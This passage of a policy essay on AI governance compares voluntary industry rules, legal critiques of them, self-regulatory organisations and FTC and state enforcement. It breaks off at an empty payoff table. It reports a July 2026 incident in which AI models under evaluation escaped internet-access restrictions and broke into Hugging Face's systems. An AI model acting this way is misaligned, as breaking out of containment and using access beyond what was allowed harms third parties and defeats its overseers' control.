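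Governments have also founded their own testing institutes. The UK set up what is now called the AI Security Institute in 2023. The government pays its staff, so a displeased developer can't cut their salaries. But the developer can still refuse to hand over an unreleased model, because the institute tests such models by agreement with the companies. The US review under the June 2026 order also depends on the developers' consent.

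### Evaluators who need permission

Private evaluators are in a weaker position. They need access to the model, a lot of computing power to test it thoroughly, and perhaps facts about training that only the developer has. An evaluator who publishes a damning report may not get access to the next model. This risk can influence evaluators even if the developer never threatens them, because they know it controls access.

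METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, has tried to limit the problem by refusing payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR said the approval was required because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, and that no other report on its website had needed it.

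That disclosure is more candid than those in most of the social media articles Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, and it lets readers discount the report. But readers can't see what an evaluator left out, or learn of an evaluation that a developer never allowed. In the drug trials, most of the sponsorship effect came from unfavourable trials that stayed unpublished, which suggests that such gaps are the larger danger. A contract signed before testing would better protect an evaluator if it guaranteed publication whatever the result and let the developer remove only dangerous details. The auditors whom the signatories of the 2026 accord are now hiring will need similar terms.

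### If researchers refused the money

Defenders of company funding reply that only developers have the models and the money, so researchers who refused both would do less research and understand the systems less well. But public and non-profit bodies funded about five times as many conference papers as companies did, and governments could replace the companies' grants. Computing power is harder to replace. In 2021 industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI, much of it on products, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion.

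The reply is largely right about access. Only a platform can run an experiment across its whole network, and only a developer can let someone test an unreleased model. Even Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies keep as trade secrets, so academics who want to do good must risk conflicts of interest. They would prefer to cut the financial ties and have the law compel access, which would remove the dilemma. Until a law compels access to AI models, researchers who refuse a developer's conditions leave the study of its unreleased models to its own staff and any government testers it lets in.

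Companies pay for an estimated 70% of clinical trials, but the money comes with conditions. Journals require trials to be registered in advance, and the profession's reporting guideline, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, tells authors to state exactly what part the funder played in the design, analysis and reporting. Journals could insist on registration because drug companies want publications for their sales staff to show to doctors. AI developers need journals far less. As Gnewuch and Ruas point out, researchers cited the technical reports on Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4 even though neither went through a conference. Registration of AI safety tests would therefore need backing from someone whose approval developers need, such as a regulator, an insurer or a very large customer.

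## Why do other legal scholars reject voluntary rules?

Benkler objected to companies' influence over research and expert panels. Several other American scholars focus on the rules themselves, arguing that a rule a company writes for its own conduct cannot replace a law. Their arguments rest on different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

### Promises without a sanction

*Against AI Half Measures* (2025), by Woodrow Hartzog, Neil Richards and colleagues, is the fullest attack on weak AI rules. Hartzog teaches law at Boston University and Richards at Washington University in St. Louis, and both have written at length on privacy. The paper defines a half measure as an action or policy "not forceful or decisive enough" to respond to the risks AI poses to individuals and groups. Such measures often only prescribe a procedure or have no real means of enforcement.

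They examine four kinds. They call transparency and technical fixes, such as reducing a system's bias, "foundational and stackable", meaning these are worth having and lawmakers can build stronger rules on them. Giving individuals control over their data can help in some settings but cannot solve problems that affect a whole society. They are harshest on self-imposed standards, such as ethics codes and advisory boards, which they call "ineffective".

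They argue that a company can easily promise to avoid practices that were never part of its business while staying silent about the dubious products that make it money. If the promise is vague, nobody can show that the company broke it. If an ethics board has no authority over products, its objections change nothing, and many boards see a tool only after engineers have built it. Hartzog and colleagues cite press reports on IBM's video surveillance work for Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines and on Google's plan for a censored search engine. Both companies had publicly committed to AI ethics, but two allegations can't show how often companies break such commitments.

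The claim that ethics codes are "ineffective" is also harder to defend than the claim that they are "insufficient". The authors write that the codes are a half measure unless external legal constraints and sanctions accompany them, which implies that a code can be useful when backed by law. They hold the same view of transparency, and they later count voluntary codes among the measures worth pursuing. One possible reason to treat codes and transparency differently is that a regulator can act on a published test result but not on a general promise to be responsible. However, the FTC can act on a precise promise by treating a breach as deception. The argument is therefore strong against the principles of the late 2010s and weaker against a safety framework that names particular dangers and levels, at least until the company rewrites it.

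Most of the paper's evidence comes from privacy law. American lawmakers relied for decades on procedures and users' consent, and the authors call the result a spectacular failure, citing their own earlier submission to the FTC. The comparison suits software that makes decisions about housing, jobs or benefits. It is less useful for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the authors are wary of discussing such threats. They treat the claim that superintelligent AI threatens humanity as another story that makes the technology look inevitable and distracts from present harms.

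### The argument from delay

In his 2021 article "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law", Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave a reason to doubt that a weak rule is better than none. In passages that Hartzog and colleagues quote, he observed that the law had barely changed in response to a supposedly transformative technology, and that "what we have instead are principles". Principles multiply because an organisation can publish them on its own, whereas a law requires consensus and a rigid process. Calo granted that shared principles can lay a foundation for change. Hartzog and colleagues add that they can also postpone it, because pointing to principles and ethics committees gives an illusion of progress.

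Calo's list of those who have published AI principles includes the White House, the Department of Defense and the United Nations as well as Microsoft and Google. His complaint is therefore about soft law in general, whether it comes from governments or companies.

Ben Wagner, an academic whom The Verge quoted in 2019, directed the charge at companies specifically and, like Metzinger, called their enthusiasm for ethics "ethics washing". When researchers find that a product harms a marginalised group, the company can point to its board and its charter as proof that it is acting. This weakens the criticism, and the product does not change because the board has no power. Wagner's argument requires companies to intend the delay, while Calo's requires only that busy legislators mistake principles for progress.

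Either version depends on comparing existing laws with the laws legislatures would have passed if companies had published no principles, a comparison nobody can make directly. Legislatures also delay on their own. Hartzog and colleagues count dozens of state bills in 2024 alone that would have set up a committee or task force to study AI. They note that the work of at least one such body, in Connecticut, led directly to a substantive bill, but they call it an exception.

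Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised Facebook on its Oversight Board, has suggested that voluntary practice can prepare the way for law. He told a business school conference in May 2024 that companies need internal transparency that "will prepare you for when the government starts to mandate transparency", according to Harvard Magazine's *Proactive AI Policy* (2024). Later events partly support him. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which several already did voluntarily. New York requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

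Calo's remark that the law had barely changed is therefore out of date for the states. It is more accurate for Congress, where members were still arguing in late November 2026 about whether federal safeguards should override state laws.

Some delay in legislating may even be useful. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, is a firm critic of self-regulation. Yet in *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) calls legislating during technological change important but risky, because lawmakers tend to define the future by what they already know. This is a version of the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than the law governing it.

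### Compliance as paperwork

A new statute would end the delay but might not change how companies behave. *Industry Unbound* (2021), by Ari Waldman, studies how technology companies handle privacy. Hartzog and colleagues cite it to support their claim that industry has used audits, assessments and certifications to turn data protection law into "a managerial box-checking exercise". The law requires a procedure, the company's staff decide what counts as adequate, and the company uses the completed paperwork to prove compliance without having to change the product.

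Some statutes require disclosure of safeguards but apparently don't require the safeguards themselves. A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or propose to use. Each entry must describe the "measures in place, if any" against risks such as discrimination, so an entry reading "none" would apparently comply.

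The same worry applies to the audits in the 2026 accord. An auditor can only compare a company's conduct with some standard, and if the company has written a lenient one, a clean report means little. Wheeler objects in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Miranda Bogen, who led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asks what happens after an evaluator finds a fault. Outside testers, she said in September, "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

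Procedures have some value even without those tools, because they force a company to look for dangers and leave a record that an investigator or a plaintiff can later use. Hartzog and colleagues accept that audits and assessments are necessary to begin governing data. But they answered no when a federal agency asked in 2023 whether accountability practices could have a meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds.

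The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would supply part of what Bogen finds missing. It would require risk management, audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined revisions that would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

### Who may decide how much risk is acceptable

Some critics would object to voluntary rules even if a developer wrote strict ones, kept them and passed honest audits, because nobody elected the developer to make the rules.

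Wong argues that private rules can become public ones without going through a democratic process. Governments have left words such as "fair" and "responsible" poorly defined, so companies supply the definitions. Their practices become industry norms, and legislators who lack technical expertise may copy them into law, along with the companies' priorities. The largest companies have the most money for research and advocacy, so the rules are likely to suit them best.

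In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler asks whether the companies that hold power over AI will also write its rules, or whether "democratic institutions answerable to the public" will. Brookings, which discloses donations from Google, Amazon and Meta, still published this criticism. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (September 2026) assesses efforts to regulate the most powerful AI models and the need to make developers' decisions serve the public interest.

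Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at the UN's cultural agency UNESCO, argues in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies should not be the only ones assessing the risks of AI and "deciding how much risk our societies should accept". She was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose call for slower development of frontier models and common safety standards across the industry she welcomed. Assessing a risk is a separate task from deciding whether to accept it. A developer may well be the best judge of how likely its model is to help a novice make a pathogen, but it has no special authority to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of that is worth the model's benefits, since many of the people who would bear the risk will never use the model.

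The recent state laws offer some support for Wong's prediction. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed, and that industry would therefore resist a federal law on the same model less. But elected legislators voted for those laws and could have rejected them. A company's influence on a bill doesn't by itself make the law undemocratic, since companies influence most statutes.

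Defenders can go further and argue that an elected government may choose to let an industry govern itself. Wong notes that many countries let doctors and lawyers regulate themselves. An elected president signed the 2026 accord. A writer in City Journal considers self-regulation the most promising path to sensible measures. Approval by an elected government answers the charge that voluntary rules are undemocratic in origin, but it does less to address the concern about accountability afterwards, because Congress did not vote on the accord and the public cannot remove a company's board committee.

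### The law already in force

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, doubts that AI needs a legal regime of its own. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that the companies' proposals all aim to free AI from ordinary law. She cites a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, a new federal agency to license large models, and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate. She thinks the companies want a new regulator because it would be easier to control than the old ones, and because immunity from existing law could be worth trillions of dollars. She also blames Section 230, a statute that has shielded online platforms from many lawsuits since the 1990s and, she says, accustomed technology investors to working without ordinary liability.

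Teachout's alternative relies on companies' fear of being sued. Investors avoid products that carry heavy liability, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, can stop a company from selling shares to the public if it hides a serious risk. If the company discloses the risk, investors stay away, so a company that foresees this doesn't build the product. Teachout points out that lawsuits made cars safer and forced drugmakers to disclose dangers that regulators had missed, and that those disclosures led to further safety rules.

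The claim about investors is the least convincing part of the argument. AI executives have publicly warned of catastrophe, but according to Ramos the race has continued, and each round of training consumes vast amounts of cash. Liability is also weakest at deterring the largest harms, because a company that goes bankrupt pays the same whether it has caused a billion dollars of damage or a trillion.

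Teachout's account of what companies want is partly right. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) explains that Google wants an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight to set standards and verify voluntary audits for the most advanced models. This is close to what Teachout describes, but Google would adapt existing laws for widely used applications. OpenAI and Anthropic also took part in negotiating the Illinois law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has called this approach "reverse federalism", because state laws that match could set a national standard before Congress acts.

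In July 2026, OpenAI models being evaluated for hacking ability escaped restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. If nobody at OpenAI meant the models to enter Hugging Face, a prosecutor might struggle to prove the crime. A negligence lawsuit would not require intent, so this problem weakens Teachout's case for criminal law more than her case for private suits. Scholars discussed how government should respond to the incident at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum in November, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026).

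Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, agrees with Teachout that existing law is useful, but Teachout wants additional safety laws built on it. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026) quotes Delangue as saying he was not sure that anyone needed to "create new regulation", and that the task was mainly to enforce and adapt the law on cyberattacks.

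Heavier penalties could also make companies more secretive. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's business school, warns that companies might hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically brought punishment or a shutdown, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). His colleague Chris Parker compares this to product recalls, where a company sometimes finds a defect that neither customers nor regulators can observe. A legislature could reduce the problem by punishing concealment more severely than the fault, but a company facing ruinous lawsuits would still have a reason to keep quiet.

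### Duties, bans and lawsuits

Hartzog and colleagues offer legislators a set of tools, which they say is not their ideal scheme. A duty of loyalty would forbid a company to use people's trust against them, much as a lawyer may not profit at a client's expense. An AI assistant that steered users towards worse products because their makers paid a commission would probably breach it. A duty of care would require reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Design rules would apply to how a company builds a system, and could draw on the existing law of defective products. Hartzog and colleagues also want to ban the most dangerous systems outright and give injured people a private right of action, which would let them sue without waiting for an agency to take up the case.

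Duties of loyalty and care are hardly more precise than the words in a company's ethics code, but a court would decide what they mean, and its ruling would bind the company. These flexible duties also partly address Wheeler's worry about laws that freeze today's technology in place, because judges can apply them to systems that no legislator foresaw. The drawback is that a developer may not learn what the duty required until after the harm.

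Gabriel Weil, another law professor, would make liability central to AI governance. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's summary of a talk he gave that February, outlines three parts of his proposal. Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Compulsory insurance would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Punitive damages would address risks too large to insure, so a developer could owe large sums before a catastrophe occurred. This partly solves the bankruptcy problem in Teachout's scheme, provided courts can estimate the size of a disaster that did not occur.

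The critics agree on little beyond the need for binding law. Hartzog has argued with the philosopher Evan Selinger that face surveillance is too dangerous ever to deploy safely. Better testing would not change their minds, because a more accurate system gives the people who control it more power over everyone else. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Wheeler and Levin, 2024) proposes that government supervise the development of safety standards and then monitor compliance, while the market rewards companies that exceed them. The plan assumes that companies will build the systems. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) seeks a middle course between rules led only by industry and strict approval before release, and calls for civil society to be represented.

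They disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Hartzog and Selinger fear the harm that face surveillance causes when used as intended, so a test showing that it works well does not address that harm. The worst dangers of a frontier model, however, are mostly things its developer does not want it to do, and testing can reveal some of them in time.

The dispute over who should enforce the rules is harder to resolve. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has published a proposal for a self-regulatory organization under federal supervision. Teachout would distrust any arrangement that put most of the power in one place. She wants state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and whistleblowers all to be able to bring cases, so that a company that captured the federal regulator would still face the others. A developer might then have to satisfy fifty states and many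 juries, which is the companies' main argument for a single national standard.

### What evidence could settle

Several of these arguments can be tested. Hartzog and colleagues are wrong to call self-imposed standards ineffective if companies keep vague promises even when doing so is expensive and breaking them carries no sanction. Compliance scores and companies' behaviour under competitive pressure are both relevant evidence. The argument from paperwork would be weaker if audits regularly led developers to change a model or cancel a release. Teachout's argument depends on whether the threat of lawsuits changes what companies build and what investors fund.

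It is harder to test whether voluntary rules delay binding law, because the same few companies operate almost everywhere, leaving no unaffected country for comparison. Europe is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that voluntary rules prevent binding law altogether. The EU's expert group produced guidelines without red lines in 2019, but the EU later prohibited some uses of AI.

The legitimacy argument is different because it would hold even if companies wrote excellent rules and followed them. Evidence can show whether private rules turn into statutes, but rejecting this argument requires rejecting one of its premises. One could hold, for instance, that good results are enough to justify a rule, which is roughly how Lütge defended Facebook's money in Munich. The case for banning face surveillance also rests partly on values. Researchers can measure how often the police misuse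 the technology, but whether people should have to live under it at all is a question for voters and their representatives.

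## What is the case for letting industry lead?

Binding law for AI needs someone to write it and to revise it as the technology changes. The fullest defence of industry leadership in the United States starts from doubts that the federal government can do either. In the working paper *Governing AI Without Agencies*, George Washington University law professor Aram Gavoor (2026) predicts that soft law, especially self-regulation through self-regulatory organisations (SROs), will become a primary mechanism of American AI governance in the near term. The paper combines this forecast with recommendations, and a critic can accept the forecast while regretting it.

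### What Washington can still do

Gavoor describes Congress as slow and factional. Presidents act faster, but their AI policies vary, and a new administration can cancel the last one's work, as the Trump administration did with President Biden's AI order. Gavoor adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the agencies that would normally turn a broad statute into detailed rules.

Judges used to have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice called Chevron deference after a 1984 case. Now, with limited exceptions, they decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress told developers to take "adequate precautions" and an agency read this as requiring outside tests, a developer could sue, and the judge would not have to accept the agency's reading. A company can also challenge a rule adopted years ago if the rule has only recently harmed it,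 so old rules are less secure than they were. Companies also have stronger procedural protections when an agency tries to punish them, including, in some cases, a jury trial instead of a hearing before the agency's own judge.

These doctrines restrict agencies, but much of what the critics want doesn't depend on an agency. Congress can write exact requirements into a statute. States can pass their own laws, as California, New York and Illinois have done. The private lawsuits that Hartzog, Teachout and Weil favour go straight to court. Even if Gavoor is right about the agencies, industry is not the only alternative to them.

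Defenders of self-regulation object that relying on the states produces a patchwork of laws. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) argues that identically worded laws would not solve this, because courts and officials in each state could still interpret and enforce them differently. It says that even updating a privacy policy can cost a start-up about a tenth of its monthly budget in legal fees. Such costs are a real burden on a small company selling AI software nationwide, but they are a weak argument against laws like California's SB 53, whose main duties apply to large frontier developers.

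Congress may also become more active. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 midterm elections and take control on 3 January 2027. It lists investigations that members want to hold, which a majority can start by itself. But a new statute would need the signature of a president who has just backed a voluntary accord, or enough votes to override his veto.

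### Codes, standards and sanctions

Gavoor's designs range from voluntary codes and bodies that write technical standards, which are the weakest, to an organization that writes an enforceable rulebook, audits its members and punishes violators. Its sanctions work through membership, certification and access to markets. If hospitals and government departments bought only certified models, for example, a developer that lost its certificate would lose sales. The federal government could add pressure by tying its contracts to benchmarks. Congress could later write the scheme into law and preempt state rules that conflict or go too far.

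Gavoor sees antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as the main legal obstacle. A rule that no member may release a model before it passes a joint test could look like an agreement to hold back products, and expelling a member could look like a boycott. Gavoor therefore recommends transparent procedures, due process for members and careful limits on the information they share. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when the benefit is demonstrable.

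This creates a dilemma for Gavoor's scheme. An SRO with weak sanctions runs little antitrust risk, but critics would complain that nothing happens to a company that breaks its word. Giving the SRO power to shut a developer out of the market would answer that complaint, but companies may not dare to create such a body unless Congress exempts them from antitrust law, and Congress's slowness was one reason to turn to industry. Teachout would object to the exemption, since she counts such exemptions among the ways AI companies hope to escape ordinary law.

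Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance*, defend a milder design, in which open bodies with many kinds of participants agree on voluntary standards. They call this the most promising "second-best" approach, since practical constraints rule out ideal governance, and point to the success of standards in earlier digital technologies. An open process partly answers the objection to rules that companies write alone, but industry members diluted the texts in Brussels and at the Partnership on AI even with academics present. The precedent is also imperfect, because a phone must follow the Wi-Fi standard to connect, while a model whose developer skipped a safety test may work just as well for the customer.

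### Does credible self-regulation pay?

Gavoor uses frontier AI as a case study to argue that credible self-regulation can be "economically rational rather than merely aspirational". In a passage quoted by City Journal, he writes that an industry faces less threat of outside regulation when it adopts an effective regime of its own, and that companies do so "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, calls his plan about as close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card" as politics allows.

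Critics see the same incentive as the problem. fathomai warns in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, much as Hartzog and colleagues do, that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules. Gavoor's words "genuinely effective" matter here because weaker demand for a statute is no great loss if a private regime really protects the public. But a company also gains from a regime that only looks effective, which costs less, and legislators may not be able to tell the difference until something goes wrong.

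The claim that self-regulation benefits companies also fits poorly with Gavoor's account of government. If Congress is too slow and the agencies too weak to regulate AI, companies have little federal intervention to avoid by regulating themselves. Much of the pressure on them now comes from the states, through new statutes and lawsuits, and federal preemption would remove part of it. A preemption law that only displaced state law would give companies less reason to keep their SRO strict, though one that also kept a credible federal penalty in reserve could make up for the lost pressure.

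Insurers could also put pressure on AI developers by charging careless ones more. But fathomai argues that insurers can't price AI risks until government sets clear liability standards. If so, insurance depends on public law and can't replace it.

### The pacing problem and the information gap

Some arguments for letting industry lead would hold even if Congress and the agencies worked well. One is the pacing problem, which is that AI changes faster than the rules written for it. Lawfare gives the example of a framework designed for OpenAI's GPT-3, which would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. Gavoor writes that technical definitions expire and that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". For instance, a law that identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them would miss a later model that reached the same ability with less.

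Organisations can adopt and revise codes of conduct and certification schemes much faster than governments can change formal regulations, according to Hemphill and Longstreet (2023) in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. This kind of soft law can also apply in many countries at once because no single jurisdiction controls it. But Hemphill and Longstreet concede that soft law may also justify bad behaviour more quickly than a formal process would.

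That concession matters because a company that can tighten its safety framework in a week can loosen it just as fast. Legislators could instead put the lasting duties, such as testing models and reporting incidents, into a statute and let a specialised body revise the details. Lawfare similarly argues that a durable regulator must be able to update its requirements without waiting for Congress. Gavoor's point about the courts is strong here, because a more general statute gives developers more room to contest an agency's reading of it. Congress could reduce that risk by stating plainly which details the agency may decide.

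Government also knows less about AI models than their developers do. According to Lawfare, judging a model's risks requires details of its training data, training methods and safety tests. Some of these details are trade secrets, and others exist only as employees' know-how. Rigid rules on hiring and pay make it hard for government to recruit and keep people who could interpret them. Without this information and expertise, an agency might require useless tests and overlook necessary ones.

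Critics can accept all this and conclude that the law should compel disclosure, as Benkler wanted, but compulsion may work slowly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The complaint also notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the July attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, so developers may know more about their models than anyone else does and still not know enough to control them.

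### Voluntary practice as a stage towards law

Defenders of voluntary rules can also support making those rules binding later. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, treats voluntary rules as an early stage in making law. A company first adopts an internal policy, such as Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies and governments then agree on broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. As companies work out how to meet those goals, the methods that work become industry practice. If too few companies follow the practice, or if it proves inadequate, legislators can make it binding and add further requirements.

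When legislators codify something companies already do, they have better evidence of what it will cost and whether it will backfire. California's SB 53, with its rules on safety frameworks, fits Wildeford's account well. His cautionary example is the National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and have held up clean energy projects.

But companies choose which practices to try, and they are unlikely to volunteer one that would end a profitable product, so this process would probably never produce the outright bans that Hartzog and colleagues want. Wildeford also says the companies' good behaviour depends on governments and the public paying attention. He doubts that AI will allow enough time for safety standards to develop as they did in aviation, over decades. A dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first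 dam safety law, but a global catastrophe might leave no chance to pass a law afterwards. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start but will probably have to become binding.

### How a broken promise can reach a court

A promise can gain some legal force without new legislation. Wildeford notes that existing law already covers much of the harm done with AI. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting, the US telecommunications regulator fined him $6 million under a 1991 law on robocalls. For promises about safety, the most relevant areas of law are consumer protection and negligence.

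The FTC can act against a statement, omission or practice that is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* reports that in July 2026 the commission proposed a policy statement confirming that AI products are not exempt, but has not finalized it. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argues that the FTC could enforce the 2023 White House commitments under this authority, since it has brought hundreds of cases over statements in privacy policies that were often opaque. Most of those cases ended in settlements, so judges rarely ruled on whether a vague promise was deceptive. Reed Smith and Kelley Drye are law firms with an interest in clients taking legal risk seriously, but Kelley Drye's note does not present FTC enforcement as a substitute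 for legislation.

Suppose a developer states on its website that an independent laboratory tests every new model for hacking ability before release. The developer skips the test for one model to meet a launch date but leaves the statement up. A criminal then uses that model to shut down a hospital's computers.

The FTC would have to show that the company made the claim, that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer, and that it was material, or likely to affect the customer's choices. The statement was specific and, for this model, false, so the company would probably contest materiality, perhaps by arguing that customers chose the model for its price and never read the safety page. The FTC would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that the missing test led to the attack. If it won, it would most likely obtain an order governing the company's future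 conduct. It can generally seek a civil penalty only from a company that has broken an earlier order or a specific rule. The hospital, which may never have bought the model or read the promise, would probably get nothing.

To recover its losses, the hospital would have to sue for negligence and prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the damage. The broken promise would help to show a lack of care, because it suggests that the developer knew of the danger and considered testing practicable. Other developers' practices would also matter, because courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do, as Wildeford explains in his summary of a paper by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. A common precaution can become part of that standard even if some companies don't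 take it. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since the developer could argue that its own staff had run an equally good test.

Causation would be harder to prove. The hospital would have to convince the court that the outside test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. It might also have to answer the argument that the criminal would otherwise have used another company's model. Experts could run the missing test later, but they could only estimate what the developer would have done with the result. The developer would also argue that it is not responsible for a stranger's crime.

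If the company had quietly deleted the promise a month before the launch, customers who signed up afterwards would have seen no false statement, and the FTC's case would be much weaker. It might survive if the claim still appeared in the company's advertising. It might also survive for existing customers who had relied on the promise and heard nothing of the change, because an omission can deceive too, but that argument would mostly disappear if the company had clearly announced the withdrawal.

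The negligence case would change less, because the duty to take reasonable care doesn't depend on a promise. The hospital could still point to rivals that test their models, and could use the deleted page as evidence that the developer had once thought testing necessary. Its case would be harder if every developer had dropped outside testing, because it would have to persuade a court that the whole industry was careless. Negligence law therefore gives a company a reason to take the precautions its competitors take, even though consumer law gives it some reason to promise little.

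### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

The FTC is investigating the companies whose promises it would have to enforce. It opened the inquiry in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the companies signed the White House accord. The inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

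On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI information demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The marketing material could be the most useful for a deception case, because proving deception requires comparing a public claim with the facts. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The inquiry also covers METR, the non-profit evaluator. By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, and an investigation is not an accusation that either company broke the law.

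The FTC's investigation may influence companies before it produces any ruling. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony, and it told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. This lends some support to the view that existing law gives developers a reason to be careful.

Defenders of the 2026 accord can use the same argument, since a company that publicly promises audits and then skips them may have deceived its customers. The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which would be easier if the company had repeated it in its advertising than if it appeared only in a document for the White House. The accord has supporters at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026)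 calls it a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

The FTC is also less independent than it was when Kelley Drye's note predicted that it would probably act on the 2023 commitments. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, a translated Reuters report, says that only two of the five seats are filled, both by Republicans. President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in 2025, which helped the White House gain more control over regulators. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force working with the accord's signatories, so he is investigating some of the companies whose voluntary scheme he is helping to set up. Gavoor's complaint that executive policy changes with each administration applies to FTC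 enforcement as well.

State attorneys general don't answer to the president. In October eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading parents about the safety of ChatGPT, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. OpenAI has defended its safety measures, which include parental controls. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack is closer to the example of the skipped test. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a claim that could protect people who never used an OpenAI product or read the company's promises.

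No court has ruled on California's allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) objected that the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. A defendant in a negligence case could make a similar argument in its defence, that it was as careful as its competitors. Industry practice can therefore help or hurt a developer's case, depending on how careful the industry has been.

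## Would a well-meaning company keep its own rules under competition?

Gavoor claims that credible self-regulation benefits an industry as a whole. But a single company may do better by breaking the rules while its rivals keep them, and it may break a rule it believes in because it expects its rivals to do so first. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that an AI developer that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers, and risks losing the investors who pay for the computing power behind its next model.

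### Two developers and a safety test

Two hypothetical developers have each finished a new model. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release its model at once or test it for several months first. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one developer, and the other's payoffs are the same.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
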